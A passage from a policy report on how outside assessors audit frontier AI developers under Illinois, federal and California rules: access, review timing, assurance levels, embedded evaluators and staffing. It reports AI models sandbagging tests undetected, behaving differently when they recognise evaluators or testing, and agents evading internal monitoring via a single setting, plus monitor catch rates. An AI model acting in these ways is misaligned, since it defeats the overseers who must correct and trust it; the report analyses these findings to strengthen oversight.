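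Even that comparison overstates how well light reviews do, because the formula treats each review as independent, while similar reviews tend to miss the same things. But for a fault that is easy to see, such as a filter that staff forgot to switch on, both kinds of review would have a high *p*, and the more frequent kind would be clearly better.

The developer's staff have limited time too. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, as saying that auditors "need access to people, primarily". Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. The people who can explain a safeguard are mostly the people who maintain it, so four rounds of interviews a year would keep interrupting that work. Stationing assessors at the developer permanently would spare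 staff the repeated introductions but could make the assessors reluctant to criticize people they work with.

Monthly reports on five very large developers would also give officials 60 reports a year to read, most with little new in them. An official who has read eleven uneventful reports on a company may skim the twelfth. Opening each report with the conclusions that have changed since the last one, or a statement that none have, could help prevent this.

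A field experiment in pollution control gives firmer evidence that the number of visits can matter less than where inspectors go. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate for one group of industrial plants. They assigned the extra visits at random, so officials could not choose the targets. The plants given extra visits complied only slightly more than the others.

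The researchers attributed the weak effect to poor targeting, because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own inspections did. They estimated that when officials chose which plants to inspect, half the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Inspections chosen this way cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

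The lesson applies only partly to AI. An IVO hired by one developer can't transfer its visits to a worse one, though it can spend more of its time on the weakest safeguards. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments of whichever developers looked most worrying, and so would have more of the Gujarat regulator's freedom. The experiment also measured what extra visits added to an inspection system that already concentrated on the worst plants. No such system exists for AI developers, so the first compulsory reviews could well achieve more than the extra inspections did in Gujarat. But the result is still a good reason to put additional effort into triggered reviews before shortening the interval for everyone.

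### Findings with an expiry date

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes matching the review interval to how fast each thing changes. Assessors would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, in periodic deep assessments. New releases and serious incidents would trigger additional reviews, and automated monitoring would continuously check things that can change overnight, such as how a model responds to customers' software. The paper warns that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so each finding should state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds.

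For the invented developer, the arrangement might look like this:

| Question | When to check | What would end the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Can the safety officer really stop a release? | Once a year | The officer leaves or loses the power to delay a launch |
| Is the biological threshold low enough? | At every change to the framework | The developer changes the threshold, or new evidence shows that weaker models help novices |
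| Could the model help an attacker? | Before wide internal use and before release | The developer adds more training or gives the model new tools |
| Does the filter block dangerous requests? | Every day, by automated test | The share blocked falls below a stated level, or someone publishes a way around it |

Under this arrangement, the finding on the filter would have expired on the day of the April incident, without a decision by the IVO, and the developer would have had to earn a new finding. This automatic expiry is the main advantage over the FRONTIER Act's off-schedule reports, because an IVO may be slow to admit that it was wrong.

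An expired finding would mean only that nobody had checked the model under the new conditions, not that the model was dangerous. Readers could easily confuse the two, and a developer whose findings lapsed every week could fairly complain. The developer would also have an incentive to negotiate conditions so loose that they never failed. The assessor should therefore write the conditions and publish those that would not help an attacker, so that outsiders could point out when one had failed.

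A model that recognizes a daily automated test could pass it and still help a customer with a request it should refuse. Krywko describes research by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, which found that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on who they identify as the user. They tended to answer more cautiously when they identified the user as an employee of an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have identified the user. A filter that works separately from the model should therefore be easier to test every day than the model's own refusals.

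## What the assessor must be able to see

An assessor can test a developer's filter every day only if the developer allows it. In Illinois, an auditor might not have the right to send the filter even one request, because the access clause mentions only "materials". The FRONTIER Act would give its annual auditor broader access and restrict the limits a developer could place on an IVO.

### The three access clauses

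| | Illinois Act, section 10(d)(1) | FRONTIER Act annual audit, section 4(c)(1) | FRONTIER Act recurring review, section 5(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor gets | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Materials, records, personnel, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" | Same as the federal audit |
| Timing | None stated | "Timely" | "Timely", on request |
| Reasons for security limits | Business secrets, cybersecurity, national security, public safety | Same as Illinois | Business secrets |
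| Test the limits must pass | None stated | None stated | Reasonable and "narrowly tailored" |
| What the report must disclose | Nature of the information reviewed | Nature of the information reviewed | Every material limit on scope, access or information |

The clause that the Illinois General Assembly passed extends to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. "Materials" would normally mean documents and data, including test logs. The word doesn't cover employees, and it probably doesn't cover a model running on the company's servers. An auditor could argue for interviews because the report must assess the "empowerment" of senior staff, which is hard to do without talking to them. A court might agree, but listing the interviews and systems in the contract before the audit starts would be safer.

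The annual auditor would not need this argument under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, because the clause names personnel and systems. But what is "reasonably necessary" depends on the job, so the same words could give two assessors different access. An annual auditor checking whether a developer ran a biological test before release needs the test log. An IVO deciding whether the test would catch a dangerous model can reasonably ask to use the model.

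Neither text provides a quick way to settle disputes over what is necessary. The FRONTIER Act would let the Attorney General seek an injunction and up to $1 million for each day a developer withheld access, but the lawsuit could easily outlast a six-month review. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends independent mediation, which would be faster.

In both annual audits, the developer may ban note-taking and copying and let the auditor read materials only on its premises. An auditor who read 300 test logs without taking notes would struggle to compare a log from March with one from October, or to defend a finding that the developer later disputed. An IVO could object that a total ban on notes is not narrowly tailored if notes on a company laptop would be just as safe.

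The IVO must also keep the materials supporting each report for at least five years, so a developer could hardly insist that it keep nothing. Neither text gives the annual auditor this duty. If someone questioned an audit three years later, the evidence might exist only in the developer's files.

The IVO clause also has a gap, because it lets developers set security limits only to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If an IVO's biologists got a model to write working instructions for a pathogen, the output would be dangerous but unlikely to be a trade secret, so the developer would have no clear power to control how the IVO stored it. The Under Secretary could probably address this in the licensing rules.

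An assessor who can't get enough evidence should say so in the verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends drawing adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and cites financial auditing standards as a model. Under those standards, an auditor who lacks sufficient evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. An Illinois auditor could likewise report that there wasn't enough evidence to determine whether the developer "substantially complied".

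### What documents can miss

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to monitor every AI agent its staff use. An auditor who sees only documents would read the monitoring policy, the coverage figures and perhaps a sample of alerts. These could all have been prepared in good faith, and the developer could still be breaking its promise without knowing it.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks on site at Anthropic attacking part of the company's system for monitoring internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so an agent could escape monitoring by changing one setting. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A bug also made the system miss calls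 by subagents, which are agents that another agent starts. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours of METR identifying it.

Coverage figures can also mislead, because a percentage of traffic gives an agent editing a spreadsheet the same weight as an agent practising cyberattacks. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

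Documents are the best evidence of what a company decided and when. Some of the most useful record internal disagreement. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received an unredacted draft of a critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. An auditor should ask specifically for internal critiques, because a developer might not think of them as evidence of compliance.

### Which access tests which claim

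Assessors can get access to the company as well as the model, and access to the model comes in several levels. *Query access* means sending requests to the model and reading its replies, as a customer does. *Partial internal access* lets the assessor do things customers can't, such as read the model's raw reasoning or switch off its filters. Access to the *weights and internals*, the deepest level, lets the assessor retrain the model and study the calculations inside it.

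| Access | A claim it can test | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | "The released model refuses to help make a pathogen" | Abilities that the model hides or that need skilled prompting |
| Partial internal access | "Without its filter, the model succeeds in only six trials out of ten" | Abilities that would appear after more training |
| Weights and internals | "The model could not do this even if a thief retrained it" | How staff and customers actually use the model |
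| Documents | "We ran the test before release and a senior officer approved the result" | Faults that nobody recorded |
| Staff interviews | "The safety officer can stop a release" | Anything staff do not know or will not say |
| Live monitoring | "The filter is running on all customer traffic today" | Activity that the monitoring system does not record |

Query access is the easiest kind of access to give, but also the easiest to defeat. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its Astra model, when told to, could deliberately do badly in tests without alerting monitors built to catch this. Access to raw reasoning helps but does not fully solve the problem. In METR's experiments, monitors caught an average of 80% of bad behaviour when they could read the agent's reasoning and 52% when they could not. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR raw reasoning from their most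 capable internal models for its pilot assessment in February and March.

Versions of a model saved during training can also reveal things the finished model does not. While OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, the share of cases in which the model wrote about being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Later training might teach a model to stop writing about being tested without changing how it behaves, and an assessor with only the final version would then see nothing unusual.

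Assessors usually need several kinds of access at once. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had transcripts and could question staff, but they could not query the model involved, so they could not rerun it to check their explanation of what the agents had done. They also could not get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, mostly because test machines had reset or shut down early.

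### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* are cumulative, so each level includes the access below it.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Confidence | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, raw reasoning, switchable filters, some documents and interviews | No glaring problems in one system, largely on the company's word | Gaps between documents and practice |
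| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial internal access, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across teams | Conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence | Problems outside the sample, sustained concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Weights and internals of all models, continuous monitoring, power to examine anything | Conclusions are highly likely to be true | Extremely sophisticated deception |
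| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Conclusions hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

The January 2026 paper described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and projected that AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year. It said AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Its cost estimates, which it described as very uncertain, were $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

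These sums are small for the companies involved. A developer just above Illinois's revenue threshold of $500 million would spend about 0.2% of a year's revenue on a $1 million audit. A developer just large enough for the federal audit could have much lower revenue, but it would be spending an average of $333 million a year on AI, and the same audit would add about 0.3% to that spending.

Neither law mentions these levels, and the paper does not rate the two laws, so matching them is a matter of interpretation. On a strict reading, the Illinois law does not guarantee even AAL-1, because a developer could refuse to let the auditor query a model or interview anyone. But the auditor's access to unredacted documents would exceed what AAL-1 requires, and the audit could reach AAL-2 if the developer cooperated.

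The federal annual audit could reach AAL-2 without relying on the developer's goodwill. One of the paper's sample conclusions for that level is that the company followed its own release procedure, which is the kind of thing a compliance auditor has to determine. But the bill sets no minimum duration, and a three-week audit would be AAL-1 at best.

The recurring review fits AAL-2 most closely and has some features of AAL-3, such as ongoing contact with the developer. It falls short of AAL-3 partly because the IVO could demand only what its assessment reasonably required. The assessment would also cover only models above the computing threshold, whereas an AAL-3 assessor would examine every model. None of the legal designs would reliably catch a developer determined to deceive its assessor.

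A higher level also doesn't change the question. Even an AAL-3 compliance audit would not address whether a nine-in-ten biological threshold was too high.

### Assessors inside the company

An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer for a time, with access close to that of the company's own risk staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We must pace the frontier* that his company was "unilaterally committing" to host a team of these assessors. He promised the team ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of internal risk staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar commitment to employee-like access.

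An IVO would get access "upon request", which works only if it knows what to request. Nobody outside Anthropic would have thought to ask about the setting that let agents escape monitoring. An embedded assessor can attend meetings, read internal messages and ask an engineer to show how a system works, and so can find problems that no one had listed.

Charnock and colleagues, whose paper appeared the same month, set out how they think embedding should work. Assessments should cover at least three subjects related to the company's own use of AI:

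- whether monitoring covers the agents that matter, catches harmful behaviour and brings it to someone's attention in time;
- whether security controls and permissions would contain an agent that escaped monitoring;
- whether models stay aligned throughout training and use, and whether today's alignment methods will work on more capable models.

Evaluators should have the same access as staff doing similar work, and the developer should have to explain any refusal. The two sides should agree in advance on access, information security, independence and legal protection for good-faith testing. The assessment should run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer should be able to redact sensitive information but not findings it merely dislikes, and the evaluators should state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The developer should publish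 its own response and give reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

These terms are stricter than the FRONTIER Act's in some ways. The public would get reports twice as often and could read the developer's response, which the bill does not require developers to publish. But this arrangement is voluntary, so the developer could end it, whereas the bill would legally require very large developers to have an IVO. An IVO could combine the two approaches by asking for desks, laptops and standing permissions as part of its "ongoing monitoring". The bill doesn't mention embedding, but its list of records, personnel and systems seems broad enough to allow it.

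The proposed minimum scope has a large gap, because all three subjects concern what happens inside the company. It would not cover the nine-in-ten threshold or a customer trying to make a pathogen. The proposal starts with internal use partly because it is hard to assess from outside, and the scope is meant to grow. Until it does, an embedded team would need to work alongside evaluators who test for misuse.

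Anthropic's first arrangements have the same imbalance. On 15 October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk teams. The company is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
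| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier, while SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first. The evaluator best placed to assess a biological threshold therefore has the least access and the weakest right to publish, although Anthropic said it would consider expanding both after the review.

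Anthropic has put customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture off limits even to METR. Architecture, the basic design of a model, can matter for safety. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators measure whether a new architecture gives a model more control over its written reasoning, since monitors depend on that reasoning. METR could still test for this effect, but without knowing what had changed in the design.

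### When the model recognizes the assessor

In August 2026, Transluce published its finding that models respond differently to different users, so even an assessor with very good access can get a false picture. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, explains how a model can tell who is asking. Tools such as Claude Code put the user's email address into the text the model reads, and models can identify some people from their writing style alone.

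High Learning Rate's *Models Notice Who Is Asking* (2026) tested 280 identities on 24 models and four tasks. Famous names in AI produced small but significant changes in behaviour. With some AI researchers and staff of AI organizations, models could be less confident about their own behaviour, less suspicious of potentially harmful requests and more likely to reason before answering. The effects varied by model and person.

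A model that trusts a well-known researcher might help with a request it would refuse from a stranger, which would make the developer's safeguards look weaker than they are. Extra reasoning might make the model look more careful than it is with ordinary customers. Because the distortion could go in either direction, an assessor can't simply correct for it.

One way to check whether a model treats a recognized assessor differently is to send the same requests under the assessor's name, under an invented name and with no name, and have someone else write them to disguise the style. Detecting a small difference takes many trials. If a model helps strangers with 10% of dangerous requests and a recognized assessor with 12%, the assessor would need about 3,800 trials under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An assessor should therefore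 negotiate a query limit well above a normal customer's.

Records of ordinary use are better evidence because the users are not testing the model. An assessor could check whether the model refuses dangerous requests from customers as often as it refused similar requests in tests. The federal clauses cover "records", and Illinois's "materials" probably includes them too. But Anthropic withholds this customer data from METR, and customers have good reason to want their conversations kept private.

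As a compromise, the developer could run the assessor's search on its own servers and return only the totals. The assessor could first plant a few dozen test conversations through ordinary customer accounts, then check that the search found them. This would protect customers and still give the assessor some reason to trust the totals.

### Leaks and theft

Developers' main objection to deep access is that their secrets could reach competitors. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An embedded evaluator may also learn things by accident, for example by overhearing a conversation about an unreleased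 product.

Remote work has its own risks because the developer has to give the evaluator passwords or digital keys that work over the internet. An attacker who stole them might be able to copy a model's weights or remove its safeguards. On site, the developer can provide its own laptops, record what each evaluator opens and cut off access at once. Charnock and colleagues therefore argue that embedding evaluators makes it safer to share the most sensitive systems, even though the evaluators will see more.

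They also recommend background checks, restrictions on taking copies off site and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have examined. With rules like these, an evaluator could pose less risk than an ordinary employee, who may be able to leave for a rival immediately.

Having employees watch the evaluators is the most questionable of these protections. An engineer is unlikely to criticize a safeguard in front of a colleague who may report the conversation to management. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends preventing developers from observing an auditor's tests, because a developer that saw them could prepare its models for the next round. An escort would be reasonable in a room where evaluators can reach model weights, but not in a private interview. Under the FRONTIER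 Act, an IVO could argue that an escort at every meeting was not "narrowly tailored".

The bill creates a security risk by requiring IVOs to keep their supporting materials for five years. An IVO with three clients might hold detailed evidence of how to get past all three developers' safeguards, which would make it an obvious target for hackers. The Under Secretary could let IVOs store the most dangerous material in sealed archives at the developer's premises, as long as the developer couldn't open or alter them.

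Developers also worry that courts could order them to disclose assessors' papers. Charnock and colleagues describe how a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Illinois exempts auditors' working papers held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar exemption for materials that reach the Under Secretary. Neither exemption clearly prevents someone suing the developer from demanding the same papers in court, so a cautious legal department might still try to limit what an assessor receives.

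Sampling can reduce the amount of sensitive material a developer shares with an assessor. Training environments are valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer would lose little by showing an assessor 50 out of 5,000. The assessor should choose the 50 at random from a complete list, because a developer that chose them could leave out the ones in which its model learned to cheat.

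## Who is qualified, and how many assessors there are

Assessors can choose 50 training environments at random without special skill, but they need it to recognize the ones in which a model learned to cheat. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, wrote that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies that build them. A law therefore has to set a standard of competence that keeps out weak assessors without excluding nearly everyone.

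American lawmakers have tried three approaches. Illinois lets developers choose their assessors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license assessors for the recurring review. California has a compulsory register and a voluntary credential.

| | Who decides | What the assessor must show | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois annual audit | The developer | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of hiring frontier safety specialists | Audit duty begins 1 January 2028 |
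| FRONTIER Act recurring review | Under Secretary | An adequate plan of methods, staff and subcontractors; independence from the AI industry | Licensing rules due 180 days after enactment |
| California register (AB 1405) | The auditor applies to the state | Services, certifications held and a standard operating procedure | Register due by 1 December 2027; compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| California IVO credential (SB 813) | Government Operations Agency | Expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing how to measure them | Criteria due by 1 May 2027 |

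### Illinois leaves it to the developer

An Illinois auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for its annual audit. Neither text requires an exam or a licence, and no official approves the auditor in advance. The Attorney General could later argue that an auditor was unqualified, but the audit might be over by then.

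The rule is easier to satisfy than it looks, because it concerns whom the firm has hired in the past and does not clearly require those specialists to work on the audit. An accounting firm that hired two safety researchers for a project in 2026 could argue in 2028 that it still qualified, even if both had left.

Even so, the law firm Latham & Watkins expects the rule to limit the choice of auditors significantly at first. Its *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. It suggests that developers consider firms from neighbouring fields, such as cybersecurity auditing and SOC 2 work, which checks how a service company protects its customers' data. The simplest solution is probably a mixed team, since the words "contracting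 with" allow an accounting firm to bring in researchers without employing them permanently.

### The FRONTIER Act would license a plan

Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, an organization applying to become an IVO would submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan would have to describe the applicant's testing methods, give the technical qualifications of its staff and any subcontractors, and explain how it would prescribe corrective actions and check that developers had carried them out. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks could advise the Under Secretary on whether to grant the licence. This is a much stronger check than Illinois's, because an official would examine the assessors' qualifications before they started work.

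To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses achieve acceptable mitigation. Read literally, this test would exclude every applicant, because an IVO can only recommend changes and no plan could ensure that a developer made them. The Under Secretary would presumably ask whether the plan was likely to find serious weaknesses and lead to sound recommendations, and the bill should be redrafted to make that the test.

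Letting an IVO hire a laboratory for the biological work would help, because few organizations have specialists in every relevant field. The laboratory would have to follow the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality as the IVO, which might discourage small specialist groups.

Subcontracting does not increase the number of biologists, though. If three IVOs listed the same laboratory in their plans, all three licence holders would rely on one biology team. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs and their capacity. In those reports, the office should count specialists by field and include each specialist only once.

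The government would also need its own experts to judge the plans. Its AI testing centre, formerly CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year. That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The expert panels could provide some of the needed expertise, but they would draw on the same people IVOs were trying to hire.

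### California registers auditors

California regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to hire them. Under AB 1405, from 1 January 2029 nobody in the state may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency. Mondaq describes these as audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Applicants must list the California laws they audit against, any certifications and their services, and submit a standard operating procedure that refers to recognized standards. Auditors must keep their audit reports for at least ten years.

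As described, registration does little to establish competence, because applicants have to disclose relevant certifications but don't seem to need any. Licensed accountants in good standing automatically satisfy some of the law's independence and reporting rules, which should make it easier for accounting firms to enter the market. But an accounting licence doesn't show that someone can evaluate a test of an AI model's knowledge of biological weapons.

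An auditor who audits a San Francisco company under Illinois law may need to register too. A check against Illinois law alone might not count as a covered audit. But California's SB 53 requires a very similar framework, so the auditor would examine many of the same controls, and it would be safer to register.

Under SB 813, a voluntary credential, the state will designate auditors as IVOs if they demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying suitable metrics and methods. A committee analysis of an earlier version of the bill for the California Assembly called IVOs "effectively super-auditors" who could judge whether a system went beyond minimum compliance. SB 813's IVOs have the same name as those in the FRONTIER Act, but no California developer has to hire one, and the state credential would not count as a federal licence.

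### What Executive Order N-9-26 changes

Governor Gavin Newsom sped up both laws nine days after signing them, through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) of 18 September. SB 813 had given the agency until 1 January 2028 to set up the credential, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The order requires the agency to publish the application procedures and criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier, and to set up the auditor register and start registering auditors by 1 December 2027. The order does not change when registration becomes compulsory, so auditors should have 13 months to register.

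The order also asked the agency to report by 16 November 2026 on whether California should:

- require all large frontier developers to have IVOs on site for periodic audits and evaluations;
- require independent verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file;
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO checking regularly that it works;
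- expand the definition of a critical safety incident to cover more cases in which a developer loses control of a model.

The first three would all create work for assessors. They would also apply to more developers than the federal recurring review, because California counts a frontier developer as large once its annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

The agency consulted four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who helped devise the idea of licensed private regulators. The resulting recommendations include state safety standards and independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and assess developers continuously, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous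 AI models*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked technical expertise or independence.

These recommendations have no legal force until the legislature, which returns on 7 December, acts on them. If it adopts them, California will replace its voluntary credential with something much closer to the federal licence.

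### The skills each design needs

A compliance auditor needs to know how to choose a sample, trace a decision through company records, interview the people involved and document the evidence. These are ordinary auditing skills. The team also needs someone who can read an evaluation log.

An adequacy reviewer also has to judge the evaluation itself, along with the developer's security and safeguards. Krywko reports the view of Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, that an audit team needs expertise mirroring the development team "role for role". If a role at the developer has no counterpart on the audit team, Chiodo argues, nobody can audit that role. Applied to the two designs, the argument might produce a list like this:

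| Role at the developer | For a compliance audit, the assessor must be able to | For an adequacy review, the assessor must be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model | Confirm that staff followed the promised procedures | Recognize training that rewards cheating or concealment |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Match test logs to release dates | Judge whether the test would detect a dangerous model |
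| Builds filters | Confirm that the filter was on | Try to get past it |
| Secures model weights | Check for the promised controls | Judge whether a skilled thief could defeat them |
| Monitors AI agents | Check the promised coverage | Find ways an agent could avoid the monitoring |
| Approves releases | Trace who approved what, and when | Judge whether the evidence justified the release |

Chiodo's argument is much stronger for adequacy than for compliance. An auditor who has never designed a test can still establish that one took place after a release. But METR needed detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure to discover that an agent could escape the company's monitoring by changing one setting. A review team of biologists and lawyers would almost certainly have missed it.

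An assessor does not necessarily need as many people as the developer. One person can sometimes cover two roles, and two researchers found serious gaps in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks. But those researchers examined one system, while an IVO has to reach a conclusion about all of a developer's safeguards. An IVO with no one who understands model training should list this among the limitations in its report.

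### Who does this work now

A few specialist organizations have done the outside assessments so far. METR mainly studies autonomous agents and the systems that monitor them, sometimes with help from Redwood Research. SecureBio assesses biological risks, Irregular tests models' hacking ability, and Transluce studies how models behave. Each could contribute usefully to an IVO, but an adequacy review would need most of these skills together.

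Assessors' published team sizes are small. Four METR researchers worked on its study of AI-driven research at Anthropic, and six METR employees have the deepest level of access there. METR takes no fees from developers, so more demand for its work does not automatically pay for more staff.

Governments also employ evaluators, including at Britain's AI Security Institute, whose budget is about $80 million a year, an estimate based on the Associated Press's comparison. They could help check an IVO's work or develop tests for it. But a developer could not count on hiring them to satisfy an American law, so they do little to ease the shortage of private assessors.

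Developers also compete with assessors for the same people. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, which pays more than universities can. Outside evaluators also need computing power to run large tests, and close to 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned. Conflict-of-interest rules further reduce the number of eligible assessors, because the people who best understand a developer's systems have often recently worked for that developer.

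Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Of the people who worked on their report, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the state's Office of Emergency Services. They worked on policy rather than model testing, but the state will also have to compete with AI developers for testers.

One of California's recommendations could make this slightly worse. It would fund CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors. Public computing could help independent evaluators, but a surcharge on audit fees adds more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a superficial one. A charge based on the developer's revenue would raise the money without discouraging thoroughness.

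### How many people five developers would need

Suppose each adequacy assessment takes ten people three months, or 30 person-months. For the roughly five very large frontier developers, one assessment each a year would take 150 person-months, and two would take 300. If each assessor has nine months a year for assessments, with the rest going on leave, training and developing new tests, the work requires the following staff:

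| | Assessments a year | Person-months each | Total person-months | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year, full depth | 5 | 30 | 150 | 17 |
| Twice a year, full depth | 10 | 30 | 300 | 33 |
| Twice a year, half depth | 10 | 15 | 150 | 17 |

If thirty-three people each cost $500,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be about $17 million, or $3.3 million for each developer. That is about 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company just large enough to need an IVO, so the developers could easily afford salaries that attract good people.

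The difficulty is finding 33 people with the right mix of expertise. If they had to cover ten specialisms, each would have only three or four people, spread across five companies. Losing two biologists to a developer could delay several reviews. The total also excludes staff for the annual compliance audits, though ordinary auditors, who are more numerous, could do some of that work.

Halving the depth would keep the total at 150 person-months, but the results would depend on how the IVO did it. Five people working for three months would have time to build and run tests, but on Chiodo's argument they would leave some of the developer's roles unexamined. Ten people working for six weeks could cover every role but might have to rely on the developer's tests. Six weeks is also too short for AAL-2, the second of the four assurance levels. The government would receive twice as many reports, with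 less reason for confidence in each. That might be acceptable for checking whether a known weakness had been fixed, but a poor way to look for new ones.

Timing also affects how many assessors are needed. If all five assessments took place in the same three months, IVOs would need 50 people at once and have little work for them between rounds. The Under Secretary could avoid this by setting reporting rules that stagger the reports through the year.

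### Phasing in the duty

One response to the shortage is to delay the requirements. Illinois has given developers and auditors until 2028 to prepare, and the federal reviews would not begin until a licensed IVO can take on a client. A delay gives new firms time to recruit and develop methods, but in the meantime nobody has to check the safeguards on increasingly capable models.

The federal trigger doesn't account for whether IVOs have the capacity to assess every developer. If an assessment takes ten people three months, an IVO with one full-time team could complete at most four a year, enough for two developers assessed every six months. Yet licensing that IVO would start the one-year period for all five developers. If no other IVO had entered the market a year later, three developers would be breaking the law because they had nobody to hire.

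If no suitable organization applied for a licence, the duty would never begin. Developers could cause this unintentionally by hiring the people who might have founded an IVO.

Illinois's fixed date avoids this problem and gives firms a better reason to recruit, since they know when developers will need audits. But if there are too few good auditors in 2028, developers will still have to hire someone, and the loose competence rule will let them hire weak auditors. A better federal rule would set a fixed start date and limit the first round to the most urgent subjects, such as biological and cyber risks. It could add the rest a year later, as more specialists became available.

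### Automating part of the work

Another reply is to use AI for some of the assessment. Anthropic has already used Claude to review 9.2 million test transcripts, far more than any team could read. An auditor could use similar tools to compare every release with its test records, which would also avoid the risk that a small sample would miss violations.

The saving depends on how much of the job is this kind of work. Suppose half of a 30-person-month assessment is reading records, and AI makes that half five times faster. Each assessment would then take 18 person-months, and ten would take 180, only 20% more than five would take without AI. Even if reading took no time, each assessment would still need 15 person-months for interviews, new tests and judgements about risk.

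Automation should therefore help compliance audits more than adequacy reviews. A model can find a release that came before its test, but it can't settle whether a nine-in-ten biological threshold is too high. Searching records also tends to find problems that assessors already know to look for. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, similarly told Krywko that checking random samples of AI conversations by hand doesn't let people anticipate new problems.

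According to Mondaq, California's SB 813 requires the state to let developers reuse reports prepared for substantially similar requirements, after checking for gaps. An IVO could likewise save time by starting from an annual auditor's release records instead of collecting them again.

Reuse and automation both carry errors from one assessment into the next if nobody checks for them. An assessor using AI to search for violations should first plant known violations in a copy of the records and count how many the tool finds. The assessor should also not rely solely on a model made by the company under review, because it could share the weaknesses the assessor is looking for.

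## Keeping the assessor independent of the developer

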